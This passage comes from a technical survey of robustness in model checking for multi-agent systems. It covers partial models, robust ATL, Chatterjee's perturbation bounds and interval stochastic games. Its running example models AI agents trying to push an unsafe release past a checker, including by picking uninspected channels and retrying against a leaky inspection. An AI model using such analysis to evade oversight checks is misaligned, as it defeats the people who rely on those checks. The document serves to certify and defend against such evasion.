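Here "unknown" means only that the table is incomplete. This is different from the gap between the two certificates in games with simultaneous choices. In the original pipeline, the agents cannot force U and the checker cannot prevent it, even though the engineer knows the whole table.

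### When "unknown" is too cautious

A partial model records each uncertain entry separately, so it can leave out what the engineer knows about how the entries are related. Suppose exactly one of the two scanners is broken, but nobody knows which. In either case, the agents can force an unsafe release on the channel with the broken scanner. The partial model has two uncertain entries, and the strict search fills in both as if the scanners worked. The verdict is therefore "unknown", although checking the two cases separately would show that the system is unsafe.

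In the simplest example of excess caution, p is unknown, so the rules of the logic make "p or not p" unknown too, even though every completion makes it true.

Much of the research on may- and must-transitions aims to shrink large models that are completely known, not to fill gaps in knowledge. A program merges similar states of the model. A merged state has a may-transition if at least one of its original states has a matching transition, and a must-transition only if all of them do. If the result is "unknown", the program splits a merged state and tries again, a step called refinement.

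In the pipeline with a maintenance mode, for example, if a program merges that mode with normal operation, the checker might or might not be able to inspect a channel in the merged state, because it runs during normal operation but not during maintenance. The generous search therefore finds an attack and the strict search does not. After the program splits the merged state in two, both searches find the real attack through maintenance mode.

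De Alfaro and colleagues found that models lose more information than necessary when each must-transition leads to a single state, so they let must-transitions lead to sets of states. In the version of the pipeline with a queue, where the agents commit first, "inspect channel 1" with a doubtful scanner would lead to the set {H, U}. The checker can certainly take this action, and one of the two states will certainly follow, but the model does not specify which. They prove that, with this change, the merged model is as precise as any model with the same merged states can be.

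*Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) builds three-valued abstraction into the model checker MCMAS for Strategy Logic, which is more expressive than ATL. In its scheduling example, merging states shrank the models enough to check cases that were too large for existing tools.

Three-valued verdicts are also useful when agents see only part of the state. In *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems*, Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone replace a model of such agents with one in which the agents see everything, and prove that the replacement preserves three-valued verdicts. Model checking is undecidable for agents that see only part of the state and remember everything, so no program can turn every "unknown" into a definite answer, however often it refines the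 model.

### Robust ATL grades the outcome, not the model

Murano and colleagues introduced robust ATL, whose name suggests another remedy for an inexact model. The logic has five truth values instead of two, corresponding to five ways in which "always safe" can succeed or fail on an infinite run. Each run receives the highest value whose condition it meets.

| Truth value | When is the system safe? |
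|---|---|
| 1111 | at every moment |
| 0111 | at all but finitely many moments |
| 0011 | at infinitely many moments |
| 0001 | at least once |
| 0000 | never |

The value of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G safe is the highest value that C can guarantee on every run. The extra detail does not raise the worst-case complexity of model checking, which is PTIME-complete for both ATL and robust ATL, and 2EXPTIME-complete for both ATL\* and its robust version.

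Murano and colleagues designed the logic for guarantees that rest on an assumption. Their example is an electricity grid whose operators promise stability as long as all consumers stay within their agreed limits. In ATL\*, if a single consumer exceeds the limit once, the operators are released from the promise forever. The robust version allows only a small breach of the promise when the breach of the assumption is small. For example, if consumers exceed their limits finitely many times, the grid may be unstable only finitely many times.

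So robust ATL deals with agents that break an assumption, but it takes the model itself to be exact. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction when contrasting robust ATL with its own approach, in which the model's transition probabilities may be wrong. If the engineer leaves channel 3 out of the model, robust ATL evaluates only runs of a pipeline that lacks channel 3.

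The grades also suit recoverable failures, such as an hour-long grid outage, better than irreversible ones. For the pipeline, suppose an engineer counts an unsafe release as a single unsafe moment, after which the company shuts the agents down and the system stays in H. Every run then has at most one unsafe moment, so "always safe" has at least the second-best value, 0111, whatever the checker does. But customers still have the unreviewed software, and nobody can recall it. The value 0111 also doesn't limit the number of unsafe moments, so a run with a million gets the same value as a run with one.

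In the original table, U is permanent, which describes irreversible harm better. Every run from N is then either always safe or permanently unsafe after some step, so no run receives 0111 or 0011. The agents may reach U in the first round, so the checker can guarantee safety only at the start, and the value of ⟨⟨checker⟩⟩G safe is 0001. Ordinary ATL gives a company the same answer, that the checker cannot keep the system safe.

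Robust ATL can still give a useful warning here if the formula includes an assumption. In the version with a queue, the claim "if the checker always follows its rule, the system is always safe" is true in ATL\*. Robust ATL gives a different result for a run on which the checker lapses once, the agents release something unsafe at that moment, and the checker never lapses again. On this run the assumption has the value 0111, but "always safe" has only 0001. Under the rules for "if", the whole claim has the value 0001, so the engineer learns that one lapse is enough to break the guarantee. This warning depends on the engineer having modelled the harm as permanent. If the engineer had modelled the release as a single bad moment followed by a shutdown, the same claim would have the top value, 1111.

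### Actions that nobody listed

All of these methods require somebody to write down how the model might be wrong. Alternating simulation compares the model with a second description of the system, so it can reveal a missing action only if that description includes it. A partial model can include a doubtful channel only if the engineer has thought of it, and robust ATL can measure how badly an assumption is violated only if the formula states that assumption. If a bug let anyone with upload rights switch off the checker, all three methods would miss it until somebody suspected it.

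An engineer could try to cover such surprises by adding one action, called "anything else", that the agents may have and that may lead to any state. In the generous search, the agents could then use it to go directly to U, so no system with an unsafe state in its model could get an inability certificate, however well it was built. For the addition to be useful, the engineer has to restrict where the action can lead, for example by assuming that no unlisted action can publish a release. That restriction is a claim about the real server, which searching the model cannot confirm.

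## Does the verdict survive when the probabilities are slightly wrong?

The verdict usually survives if the model and the real system allow the same transitions and differ only in their probabilities. The value of the game then changes gradually with those probabilities, so a small enough error changes it only slightly. But if the model gives probability zero to a transition that really happens one time in a thousand, the value can jump from 0 to 1.

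### Inspections that sometimes miss

Suppose the checker in the release pipeline misses a bad release on the channel it inspects with probability m. A release on the inspected channel then leads to U with probability m and to H with probability 1 − m. The best strategy for each side is still to choose a channel by tossing a coin. Half the time the agents pick the uninspected channel and succeed, and the other half they succeed only if the checker misses the release:

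value = 1/2 + 1/2 · m = (1 + m)/2

If the engineer sets m to 0.10 and the true figure is 0.12, the true value is 0.56 instead of the model's 0.55. A certificate that the value is below 0.6 is still correct, but one that it is below 0.555 is true in the model and false in reality. So the engineer needs a margin between the computed value and the threshold. Few models have such a simple formula, and for the others a theorem that gives a sufficient margin would help.

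### A bound for models with the same support

Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proved a theorem of this kind. It compares two concurrent stochastic games with the same states, the same actions and the same support, which means that after every combination of actions the same next states have positive probability. The bound uses three numbers:

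- S is the number of states;
- ε is the largest difference between a transition probability in one game and the matching one in the other;
- η is the smallest positive transition probability in either game.

From every state, the values of the two games differ by at most

(1 + ε/η)^(2S) − 1.

For a given model, this shrinks to zero as ε does. The theorem has no time limit and allows strategies that use memory and randomness. It also covers goals more complicated than reaching or avoiding a state, such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

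Chatterjee's statement defines η as the smallest probability in only one of the two games, but the proof needs the smallest probability across both. For example, if a probability is 0.10 in that game and 0.08 in the other, the larger is 1.25 times the smaller, but using η = 0.10 gives a bound of only 1 + 0.02/0.10 = 1.2.

Chatterjee argues that the assumption of equal supports is often realistic, because an engineer typically knows which variables an action can change and only has to estimate how often it changes them. This is plausible for a circuit or a protocol, but less so for a server where everyone may have overlooked an old channel or a broken scanner.

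### Why the value changes gradually

Once both sides have fixed their strategies, the game is an ordinary random process. Suppose that in each round it moves from N to U with probability p, moves from N to H with probability q, and otherwise stays at N. The probability that it ends in U is

p / (p + q).

If an error changes p and q each by a factor of at most 1 + r, it changes this fraction by a factor of at most (1 + r)².

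For processes with more states, Chatterjee uses a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell that expresses the probability of leaving a set of states through a given exit as a similar fraction. The numerator and denominator are sums of products, each containing at most one transition probability per state. Nothing is subtracted, so errors cannot grow through cancellation. Each product, and therefore each sum, changes by a factor of at most (1 + r)^S, so the whole fraction changes by a factor of at most (1 + r)^(2S). An error of ε in a probability of at least η changes it by a factor of at most 1 + ε/η, which gives the bound.

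Some runs never leave the set, so the formula does not apply to them directly. Chatterjee handles them by letting the process stop with a small probability in each round, which creates an exit from every state. The bound does not depend on how small this probability is, so it still holds in the limit as the probability goes to zero.

The bound for random processes extends to games. If one side takes its optimal strategy from one game and uses it in the other, the value it can guarantee falls by at most the bound. The second game's value therefore can't be lower than the first's by more than the bound, and swapping the two games shows that it can't be higher by more than that either.

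### A bound that is often useless

The pipeline has three states, ε is 0.02 and η is 0.10, so the bound is 1.2⁶ − 1, or about 1.99. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem gives the engineer no information in this case. The value actually changes by 0.01.

The bound is below 1 only if ε/η is less than about 0.35/S. (The exact condition is ε/η < 2^(1/(2S)) − 1.)

| States | ε/η must be below | With η = 0.01, ε must be below |
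|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.0012 |
| 100 | 0.0035 | 0.000035 |
| 1 million | 0.00000035 | 0.0000000035 |

A bound just below 1 is still worthless in practice. To get the bound down to 0.01, ε/η has to be less than about 0.005/S, where S is the number of states. Symbolic model checkers can handle models with millions of states, so the theorem will rarely give a usable bound for a realistic model.

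Chatterjee shows that the bound is nevertheless asymptotically optimal for small errors, which means no bound can grow more slowly than the number of states times the error. The example is a line of states in which the system never leaves either end state once it gets there. From any state in between, it moves one step left with probability 1/2 + ε and one step right with probability 1/2 − ε. With 101 states, a start in the middle and ε = 0, the system ends at the left with probability 0.50. An error of 0.001 raises this to 0.55, because the bias acts at every step. The theorem's bound on this change is about 0.50, ten times the actual change, but for small errors both grow in proportion to the number of states.

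Dividing by η is necessary, but this example does not show it because η is always close to 1/2. Suppose instead that in each round the agents cause harm with probability p = 0.001 and the checker shuts them down with probability q = 0.001. Harm then comes first with probability p/(p + q) = 1/2. If the true value of p is 0.002, harm comes first with probability 2/3, so an error of 0.001 in p changes the result by 1/6. When harm and shutdown are both rare, the engineer needs to know the ratio of their probabilities accurately, because even a small absolute error in one of them can change the result substantially.

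The number of states must also be finite. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that rises by one when a coin lands on tails and falls by one when it lands on heads. With a fair coin, the score is certain to eventually fall 100 points below its starting level. If tails has probability 0.51, the probability of this is only about 2%. The support is the same in both cases, but the score has no upper limit, so S cannot be finite.

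### Getting more out of the proof

The proof gives a tighter bound than the theorem's formula. (The rest of this paragraph and all of the next are derived from the proof, not stated by Chatterjee.) A state whose transition probabilities are exactly right contributes the same factor to both games, so only the states with uncertain probabilities count towards the exponent. In the pipeline, N is the only such state, so the factor falls from 1.2⁶ to 1.2², or 1.44.

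The engineer can then apply this factor to the probability of staying safe. That probability is 0.45 in the model, so in reality the checker can keep it at or above 0.45/1.44, or about 0.31. The value is therefore at most 0.69, which is still far from 0.56 but enough for a certificate with a threshold of 0.7. The calculation also shows that a value below 1 stays below 1 when the supports are equal. Chatterjee credits the corresponding result, that the states with value 1 remain the same, to earlier work by de Alfaro and Henzinger.

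Another approach is to measure how sensitive the particular model is to errors in its probabilities. *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (Su and Rosenblum, 2013) computes a "condition number" κ for each uncertain distribution in a random process. If Δ is the sum of the absolute errors in that distribution, the probability of reaching the target changes by at most about κΔ. One example is Zeroconf, a protocol in which a new device picks a network address and asks whether another device already has it. The result depends on how often the network loses these messages, which people can learn only by measuring it.

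For the pipeline with both sides tossing coins, κ is 1/4. Raising m by 0.02 also lowers 1 − m by 0.02, so Δ is 0.04 and the predicted shift is 0.01, which matches the actual shift exactly. But the method assumes that both sides' behaviour is fixed, varies only the non-zero probabilities, and is accurate only for small errors. An engineer can use it to choose a sensible margin, but not to prove that the margin is sufficient.

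If the engineer knows that m is at most 0.12, it is even simpler to compute the value at 0.12. Interval games extend this idea to models with many uncertain probabilities.

### Does the checker's strategy survive too?

The value is what the best possible checker achieves, but a company has to run a checker whose strategy is computed from the inexact model. Suppose the true miss probability is 0.10 on channel 1 and 0.12 on channel 2, while the model has 0.10 for both. The optimal strategy in the model is to flip a fair coin to choose which channel to inspect, and agents who always release on channel 2 then succeed with probability 0.56. A checker that knew the true probabilities would inspect channel 2 slightly more often and hold the agents to 0.555, so using the wrong model raises their probability of success by half a percentage point.

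Chatterjee proves that optimal strategies remain nearly optimal under small errors when the players take turns. For safety, a short derivation extends this result to simultaneous choices. The side avoiding the unsafe state always has an optimal memoryless strategy. Once the engineer fixes this strategy in both the model and the real game, only the agents have choices left, and the supports still match. The bound therefore applies, so the strategy keeps the real risk within that distance of the model's value.

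For more general goals, it is not known whether a single strategy always works for all games sufficiently close to a given one. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, recounts a 2003 result by Solan about games with long-run average payoffs. If the transition probabilities of a sequence of games approach those of a given game, and every transition with probability zero in the given game keeps probability zero, then the values of the games approach its value as well. But the nearly optimal strategies may be different for each game in the sequence. A company that only wants to keep a system out of an unsafe state does not need to know whether a single strategy always works for these more general goals.

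### A leak of one in a thousand

All of these results assume that the model's zero probabilities are correct. Suppose that, in the version of the pipeline with a queue, the checker blocks every bad release and lets the agents retry as often as they like. The value is then 0, and both the inability certificate and the prevention certificate are true.

Suppose the inspection actually lets through one bad release in a thousand, but the model leaves this out. The agents only have to keep trying, because their probability of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.999^k.

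| Attempts | Probability of an unsafe release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 |
| no limit | 1 |

An agent that tries once a minute makes a thousand attempts in less than 17 hours. With a smaller leak, the value is still 1, but the agents need more attempts on average, such as a billion for a leak of one in a billion.

The jump comes from the fraction p/(p + q). Blocked attempts do not stop the agents, so q is 0 and the fraction becomes p/p. This equals 1 for any positive p, however small. If p is also 0, the system never leaves N and the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined.

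Chatterjee uses a two-state version of this example to prove that the theorem needs equal supports. In the first process the system never leaves its initial state, and in the second it leaves with probability ε per step. The probability of eventually reaching the other state is 0 in the first process and 1 in the second, however small ε is. Fatmi and colleagues discuss the same example because it matters for verification tools that merge identical states. If the model is slightly inexact, a state that never reaches U may look identical to one that reaches it after a very rare event, and merging them hides the risk of reaching U. Fatmi and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for finding the states that remain similar under any small change in the probabilities.

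Different supports do not always make the value jump. The leak is dangerous only if the agents can retry without limit. If the checker shuts them down after the first release it catches, they get only one attempt, and the leak raises the value only from 0 to 0.001.

Plain ATL's results are confusing in these cases. It has no probabilities, so the engineer has to represent chance as an extra agent that decides whether an inspection fails. In the table, this agent counts as an opponent of whichever side is trying to guarantee something.

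| Pipeline with a queue | "The agents cannot force U" | "The checker can prevent U" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak, unlimited retries | true | true | 0 |
| Leak of 0.001, unlimited retries | true | false | 1 |
| Leak of 0.001, shutdown after the first catch | true | false | 0.001 |

The inability certificate remains true in the middle row because inspections could keep succeeding forever, although the probability of this is zero. The prevention certificate fails if there is any leak, because an inspection could then fail. That warning is right for the middle row, but the last row gets the same warning for a risk of one in a thousand. If the model omits the leak, neither certificate gives any warning.

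### If every zero is in doubt

Suppose the engineer promises only that every probability in the model, including the zeros, is within ε of the truth. If the model has an unsafe state and the horizon is unbounded, no bound below 1 on the value follows.

This is again a derivation. The engineer can change the model so that, after every combination of actions in every state, the system goes to U with probability at least ε. This means moving ε of probability from the most likely next state to U, or changing nothing if U is already the most likely. With S states, the most likely next state has probability at least 1/S, so this works for every ε up to 1/S. The changed system satisfies the promise because no probability has moved by more than ε. But whatever anyone does, the system avoids U for k steps with probability at most (1 − ε)^k, which goes to zero as k grows, so the value is 1.

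In the changed system, H also leaks to U, so harm eventually happens even if the agents never try to cause it and the company has shut them down. This would be absurd for a real release server, but the promise does not exclude it. To get an unbounded guarantee, the engineer has to claim that some probabilities are exactly zero, for instance that agents without credentials cannot publish anything. Testing alone cannot establish such structural claims. A checker that misses one time in a thousand would still get through a thousand inspections without a miss 37% of the time, so a clean run is not strong evidence against even a leak of that size.

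### A limited number of steps

With a finite horizon, the engineer can do without exact zeros. The useful measure of error here is the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of next states. For miss probabilities of 0.10 and 0.12, the distance is 0.02. If it is at most δ for every combination of actions in every state, the highest probability of harm that the agents can guarantee within k steps differs between the model and reality by at most

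1 − (1 − δ)^k,

even if the supports are different.

The proof uses coupling, which runs the model and the real system together from the same starting state, with a fixed strategy for each side. While their histories are identical, the two copies can use the same random numbers to choose actions, so every player acts the same way in both. They can also share the randomness that determines the next state, in a way that makes their next states match with probability at least 1 − δ. In the leak example, both copies use one random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.001, the real system leaks and the model does not. Otherwise, they do the same thing.

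The two histories are therefore identical for all k steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^k. When they are identical, either both copies have reached U or neither has, so the probabilities of reaching U differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^k. This bound holds for every pair of strategies, so a strategy that guarantees the agents a probability p of harm in one system guarantees them at least p minus the bound in the other.

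The result for random processes without players was already known. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) derives a tight bound of this kind, and *On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation* (2013) proves a general version by coupling. Deriving the extension to games takes only the last step above.

| Error per step (δ) | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
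|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.99996 |
| 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

To keep the total error below 0.01, δ must be below roughly 0.01/k. That may be achievable for a session of twenty steps, but hardly for an agent that runs for months.

No formula that depends only on δ and k can give a tighter bound, because the leak example reaches this one exactly. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives another example that reaches it. In most systems, though, the value changes by less than the bound. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) notes that similar bounds quickly approach 1 as the time limit grows, while the real difference is usually much smaller, because the calculation assumes the largest possible error every time. In the pipeline where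 a caught release ends the game, an error of 0.02 over 20 steps gives a bound of 0.33, but the value changes by only 0.01.

### Counting only the risky steps

Much of this excess disappears if the engineer counts only the steps at which an error can matter. Spork and colleagues present a theorem, due to Haesaert and others, for random processes without a time limit. The theorem applies when the two processes have the same dead ends, which are states from which the target cannot be reached. Their probabilities of reaching the target then differ by at most ε times the expected number of steps until the system reaches either the target or a dead end.

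The coupling argument gives a version of this for games. The two copies can separate only at a step where the model and reality have different distributions, so the probability that they ever separate is at most δ times the expected number of such steps. In the pipeline where a caught release ends the game, the model can be wrong only when the checker inspects the channel of a release. If the checker tosses a fair coin, this happens at most once, and with probability at most 1/2. The bound is therefore 0.02 · 1/2 = 0.01, which equals the real shift, and it holds without a time limit.

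This calculation gives no useful bound for the leak when retries are unlimited, because the number of risky steps is then unlimited too. But if the company shuts the agents down after 20 blocked attempts, and each attempt leaks with probability 0.001, the probability of an unsafe release is at most 0.02, however long the agents run. This bound again requires a few probabilities to be exactly zero. The counter must never miss an attempt, the agents must never be able to reset it, and H must be permanent.

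Some errors also matter more than others. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that plan with a learned world model, a program trained to predict the results of actions. Its exact formula for the error in a predicted result weights the error in each transition probability by the predicted value of the state the transition leads to. Confusing two states with the same predicted value therefore adds no error to the predicted result. The paper shows that a model can even have the maximum total variation distance of 1 from reality and still predict the correct value for every policy. But an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two almost equally good actions.

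A certificate has the same weakness when the value is very close to the threshold. Zhu and colleagues let an agent follow its world model only if the predicted advantage is larger than a bound on the model's error. Similarly, a certificate should be issued only if the value in the model plus the error bound is below the threshold. In the pipeline with m = 0.10 and a possible error of 0.02, the sum is 0.56, so the rule allows a certificate for a threshold of 0.6 but not for 0.555. The rule depends on the accuracy of the 0.02 figure, which somebody has to estimate from data.

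## Can a model checker cover a whole range of possible probabilities at once?

A model checker can cover a whole range of probabilities if the engineer can give a lower and an upper bound for each uncertain one. It can then compute the highest value of the game over all models within those bounds.

In the release pipeline, suppose the checker misses a bad release on the inspected channel with a probability m between 0.05 and 0.15. The value is (1 + m)/2, so it lies between 0.525 and 0.575. If the model uses the engineer's best estimate, m = 0.10, the value is 0.55, and a certificate that the value is below 0.57 passes. But the certificate doesn't hold for every m in the range, because the value reaches 0.575 at m = 0.15.

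When only one probability is uncertain, it is easy to see that the agents benefit most from its upper bound. Twenty uncertain probabilities have more than a million combinations of upper and lower bounds, and it may be unclear which combination is best for the agents. For example, a higher chance of returning to normal operation could give the agents another attempt or keep them away from a state where they would do better.

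### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Call a model admissible if all its probabilities lie within the engineer's bounds. A certificate for the whole range has to establish this claim:

*In every admissible model, C has no strategy that reaches U with probability d or more.*

It is easy to check a weaker claim by mistake:

*C has no strategy that reaches U with probability d or more in every admissible model.*

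The weaker claim requires C to find one strategy that works in all the models at once. In the pipeline, for example, exactly one of the two scanners is broken, but nobody knows which. This gives two admissible models, one for each scanner that could be broken, and the agents can force an unsafe release in each.

But no single strategy does well in both models. The checker can always inspect the channel whose scanner works, and the agents then succeed only if they release on the other one. Their best strategy for both models is to choose the channel by tossing a coin, which succeeds with probability 1/2. So the weaker claim is true for d = 0.9, even though in each model the agents have a strategy that forces an unsafe release.

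Real agents act in only one of the models. They may learn which one from a bug report, or pick the right channel by luck. A safety certificate therefore has to resolve every uncertainty in C's favour. The company, by contrast, has to choose one strategy for the checker without knowing which model is right, so that strategy has to work in all of them.

### Nature as an extra player

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) presents a method for interval games, which are concurrent stochastic games where the engineer knows only a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. The method adds a player called nature. After the two sides have chosen their actions, nature picks a probability distribution over next states that stays within the bounds.

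Nature always has the same aim as one of the two sides, so the method can treat nature and that side as a single player. This turns the interval game into an ordinary concurrent stochastic game. Nature can choose from infinitely many distributions, but the method needs to consider only the finitely many at the corners of the permitted range, because nature maximizes or minimizes an expected value, and an optimum always occurs at a corner.

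In the main version of the method, nature works against player 1, who is trying to reach a target. This assumption suits a drone that has to reach its destination even if the weather is worse than expected. But if player 1 is C and the target is U, it gives the lowest value in the range, 0.525 in the pipeline, and a certificate needs the highest. The certificate therefore needs the version that He and Parker call "controlled", in which nature helps player 1.

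For this version, the values satisfy the equation

V(s) = max_σ min_τ Σ_{a,b} σ(a) · τ(b) · max_P Σ_t P(t) · V(t)

in every state s that is neither unsafe nor a dead end. Here σ(a) is the probability with which C plays the joint action a in s, and τ(b) is the probability with which the others play b. P ranges over the distributions that the bounds allow after a and b, and t over the next states. The main version has min_P in place of max_P. He and Parker call this the robust Bellman equation, after the equation that standard methods use for a single decision-maker.

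The program starts with the value 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, and then repeatedly updates each remaining state:

1. For each combination of actions, it sorts the possible next states by their current value, highest first.
2. It gives every next state its lower bound. It then hands out the remaining probability from the top of the list, filling each state up to its upper bound before moving on.
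3. It computes the expected value for each combination of actions and enters the results in a table, with a row for each joint action of C and a column for each joint action of the others.
4. It solves the table as a one-round game by linear programming. The result is the state's new value.

In the pipeline, a release on the inspected channel leads to U with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, and to H with one between 0.85 and 0.95. The lower bounds add up to 0.90, which leaves 0.10 to hand out. U has value 1 and H has value 0, so U is at the top of the list and gets all of it. The table for N then contains these entries:

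| Both agents pick | Checker inspects 1 | Checker inspects 2 |
|---|---|---|
| channel 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| channel 2 | 1 | 0.15 |

If the agents pick different channels, they stay at N, which doesn't help them. Both sides do best by tossing a coin, so the value is 0.575, and a second round of updates doesn't change it. To make nature work against C, the program sorts the next states in the opposite order, which gives H the spare probability. The entries of 0.15 become 0.05, and the value falls to 0.525.

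Sorting and assigning probability is fast, so the program doesn't have to try the million combinations of bounds one by one or build the larger game that includes nature.

### When nature makes its choice

Nature could fix all the probabilities before the game starts, or it could wait until both sides have acted. He and Parker prove that the value is the same in both cases:

sup_σ inf_τ inf_P Pr(σ, τ, P) = inf_P sup_σ inf_τ Pr(σ, τ, P)

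On the left, nature responds to the players' strategies, while on the right it commits first, so C can adapt to the model. The proof again combines nature with its ally and uses the determinacy of the resulting finite game.

This theorem treats nature as C's opponent. It implies that, for independent intervals, the weaker claim is about the lowest value of any admissible model. In the two-scanner example, the single-strategy value was 1/2 even though both models had value 1. The faults in that example were linked, because exactly one scanner was broken, and independent intervals can't express such a link.

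The same argument works when nature helps C, so the checker has a single memoryless strategy that keeps the agents at or below the computed value in every admissible model. In the pipeline, this strategy is to toss a coin, which keeps the risk at or below 0.575 even if no one knows m.

(He and Parker state that the side trying to reach the target always has an optimal strategy too. Hide-or-run, the game about a single surprise audit, is a counterexample, because the agents can only approach its value. This does not affect the value itself.)

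Real probabilities may also drift. A scanner might miss 6% of bad releases one month and 14% the next. With an unbounded horizon, the worst-case value is the same whether the probabilities stay constant or change during the game, so it covers any drift within the bounds. With a finite horizon, the worst-case probabilities may depend on how many steps remain. The computed value still covers drift, but it can be too pessimistic if the true probabilities are constant.

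### How fast it is, and how much the values move

He and Parker implemented the method in PRISM-games, which extends the probabilistic model checker PRISM to systems whose components compete or cooperate. For the pipeline, an engineer would compute ⟨⟨builder, deployer⟩⟩Pmax=?[F unsafe], the highest probability of an unsafe release that the two agents can guarantee. The notation comes from rPATL, which Simaitis introduced as an extension of probabilistic ATL.

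To test the tool, He and Parker replaced exact probabilities in existing benchmarks with intervals, usually extending 0.01 on each side of the original value. They ran the tests on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Benchmark | States | Time with exact probabilities | Time with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio transmission under jamming | 1,623 | 1.39 s | 2.94 s |
| User-centric network | 104,897 | 3,526 s | 3,729 s |
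| Aloha, a protocol for sharing a channel | 413,035 | 226 s | 292 s |
| Aloha, larger version | 2,237,981 | 4,670 s | 4,261 s |

He and Parker report that when the two sides had opposite goals, using intervals to cover the whole range of probabilities at most doubled the time needed to check a single model. The jamming benchmark slightly exceeded that, at 2.1 times. The larger Aloha model was faster to check with intervals because the values settled after fewer updates.

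The number of actions affects running time more than the number of states does. The user-centric network has a quarter as many states as the smaller Aloha model but took more than ten times as long to check. In the user-centric network, one side has up to 16 joint actions in a state and the other up to 8, so the program has to solve much larger tables. A coalition of many AI agents, each with many tools, would be hard to check for the same reason.

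The program also handles players whose goals are not strictly opposed. It then looks for an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Finding one took far longer. In one robot benchmark with 20,450 states, using intervals raised the time from less than 9 seconds to about 48 minutes. An engineer does not need this version for an inability certificate, which treats everyone outside C as an opponent.

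Small uncertainties can change the values a lot. The benchmarks below assume the worst case for the player who wants to reach the goal, where every uncertain probability may be off by 0.01.

| Player 1's goal | Value with exact probabilities | Value with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reaches its target within 4 steps | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| The same within 8 steps, in a larger model | 0.66 | 0.58 |
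| The same within 12 steps, in a still larger model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Half of the radio messages get through (531 states) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| The same with more time slots (1,623 states) | 0.77 | 0.71 |

In the third row, an uncertainty of one percentage point lowers the result by ten points. He and Parker explain that bad transitions add up over longer paths in larger and more connected models. For a certificate, the problem runs in the opposite direction, because small errors in the agents' favour can add up to a much higher probability of harm. An engineer who computes a single value and guesses a safety margin could easily make it too small.

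### A warning about direction

In some of the published results, nature seems to help player 1 instead of working against it. In several benchmarks, player 1 wants to keep an expected cost low, so an adversarial nature should push the cost up. The worst-case cost can never be lower than the cost for the original probabilities, because the intervals include them. But the costs in He and Parker's tables fall when the intervals are added, for example from 4.55 to 4.39 for one robot and from 60.80 to 59.25 in an intrusion-detection model. Nature apparently made the number smaller in these runs as well.

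The same mistake could make a safety certificate wrong. If an engineer asks for the lowest probability of harm that the checker can guarantee, and nature also minimizes that probability, the tool will report the best case as if it were the worst. The pipeline is an easy test for this mistake because the right answer is 0.575 and the wrong one is 0.525. For larger models, the engineer can first compute the value with exact probabilities. If widening them to intervals lowers the probability of harm, nature is minimizing harm when it should be maximizing it.

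Value iteration introduces a smaller error, because it underestimates the danger if it stops early on an unbounded horizon. The program stops when the values hardly change, which He and Parker point out does not guarantee a particular accuracy. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) gives a stopping rule that guarantees accuracy for ordinary concurrent games. An interval game is equivalent to a larger game of that kind, so the rule should carry over, but He and Parker's program does not use it. With a finite horizon of k steps, k rounds of updates give the exact value.

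### What the intervals leave out

The method treats each of the two sides as a single player with full information. This assumption is cautious about C but not about the checker.

The intervals are also independent of each other, and this can make the result too pessimistic. Suppose each of the two scanners has a miss probability between 0.05 and 0.15, but the company has measured that the two average exactly 0.10. When the scanners have different miss probabilities m₁ and m₂, the value of the pipeline is

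(1 − m₁m₂) / (2 − m₁ − m₂).

The two always add up to 0.20, so the value is highest, at about 0.551, when one is 0.05 and the other 0.15. The interval method does not account for this link and sets both to 0.15, which gives 0.575. The certificate for a bound of 0.57 therefore fails, although the system satisfies that bound. This false alarm errs on the safe side, but in a model with many linked probabilities, false alarms could make certificates very hard to get.

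The method requires a positive lower bound on the probability of every transition that may happen, so the same transitions are possible in all admissible models. A transition that the engineer leaves out has probability zero in all of them. A certificate for the range can therefore still miss the one-in-a-thousand leak.

An engineer who suspects a leak can include it by using the interval from one in a billion to 0.001, since the method does not allow the interval from 0 to 0.001. Where the leak only helps C, nature will choose the upper bound anyway, so raising the lower bound does not change the result.

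The benchmarks did not test structural errors, such as omitted transitions. He and Parker added intervals only to probabilities that were neither 0 nor 1 in the original models, so transitions that were impossible or certain stayed that way.

### Agents that see only part of the state

In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon and colleagues study a harder version of the problem, which combines uncertain probabilities with probabilistic ATL, agents that see only part of the state, and strategies with bounded memory. Without the bound on memory, the problem is undecidable even for exact probabilities. The bound also weakens a certificate, which then does not cover agents that remember more.

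Their strategies are small automata with a fixed number of memory states. This allows some strategies that an agent remembering only its last few observations could not follow. An automaton with two memory states can record whether the morning notice named channel 1 or channel 2 and keep that information all day. An agent that remembers only its last ten observations forgets the notice after ten rounds, and any other fixed limit also fails if the wait is long enough.

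Berthon and colleagues consider three ways in which the probabilities can vary:

- Each probability may be off by at most ε.
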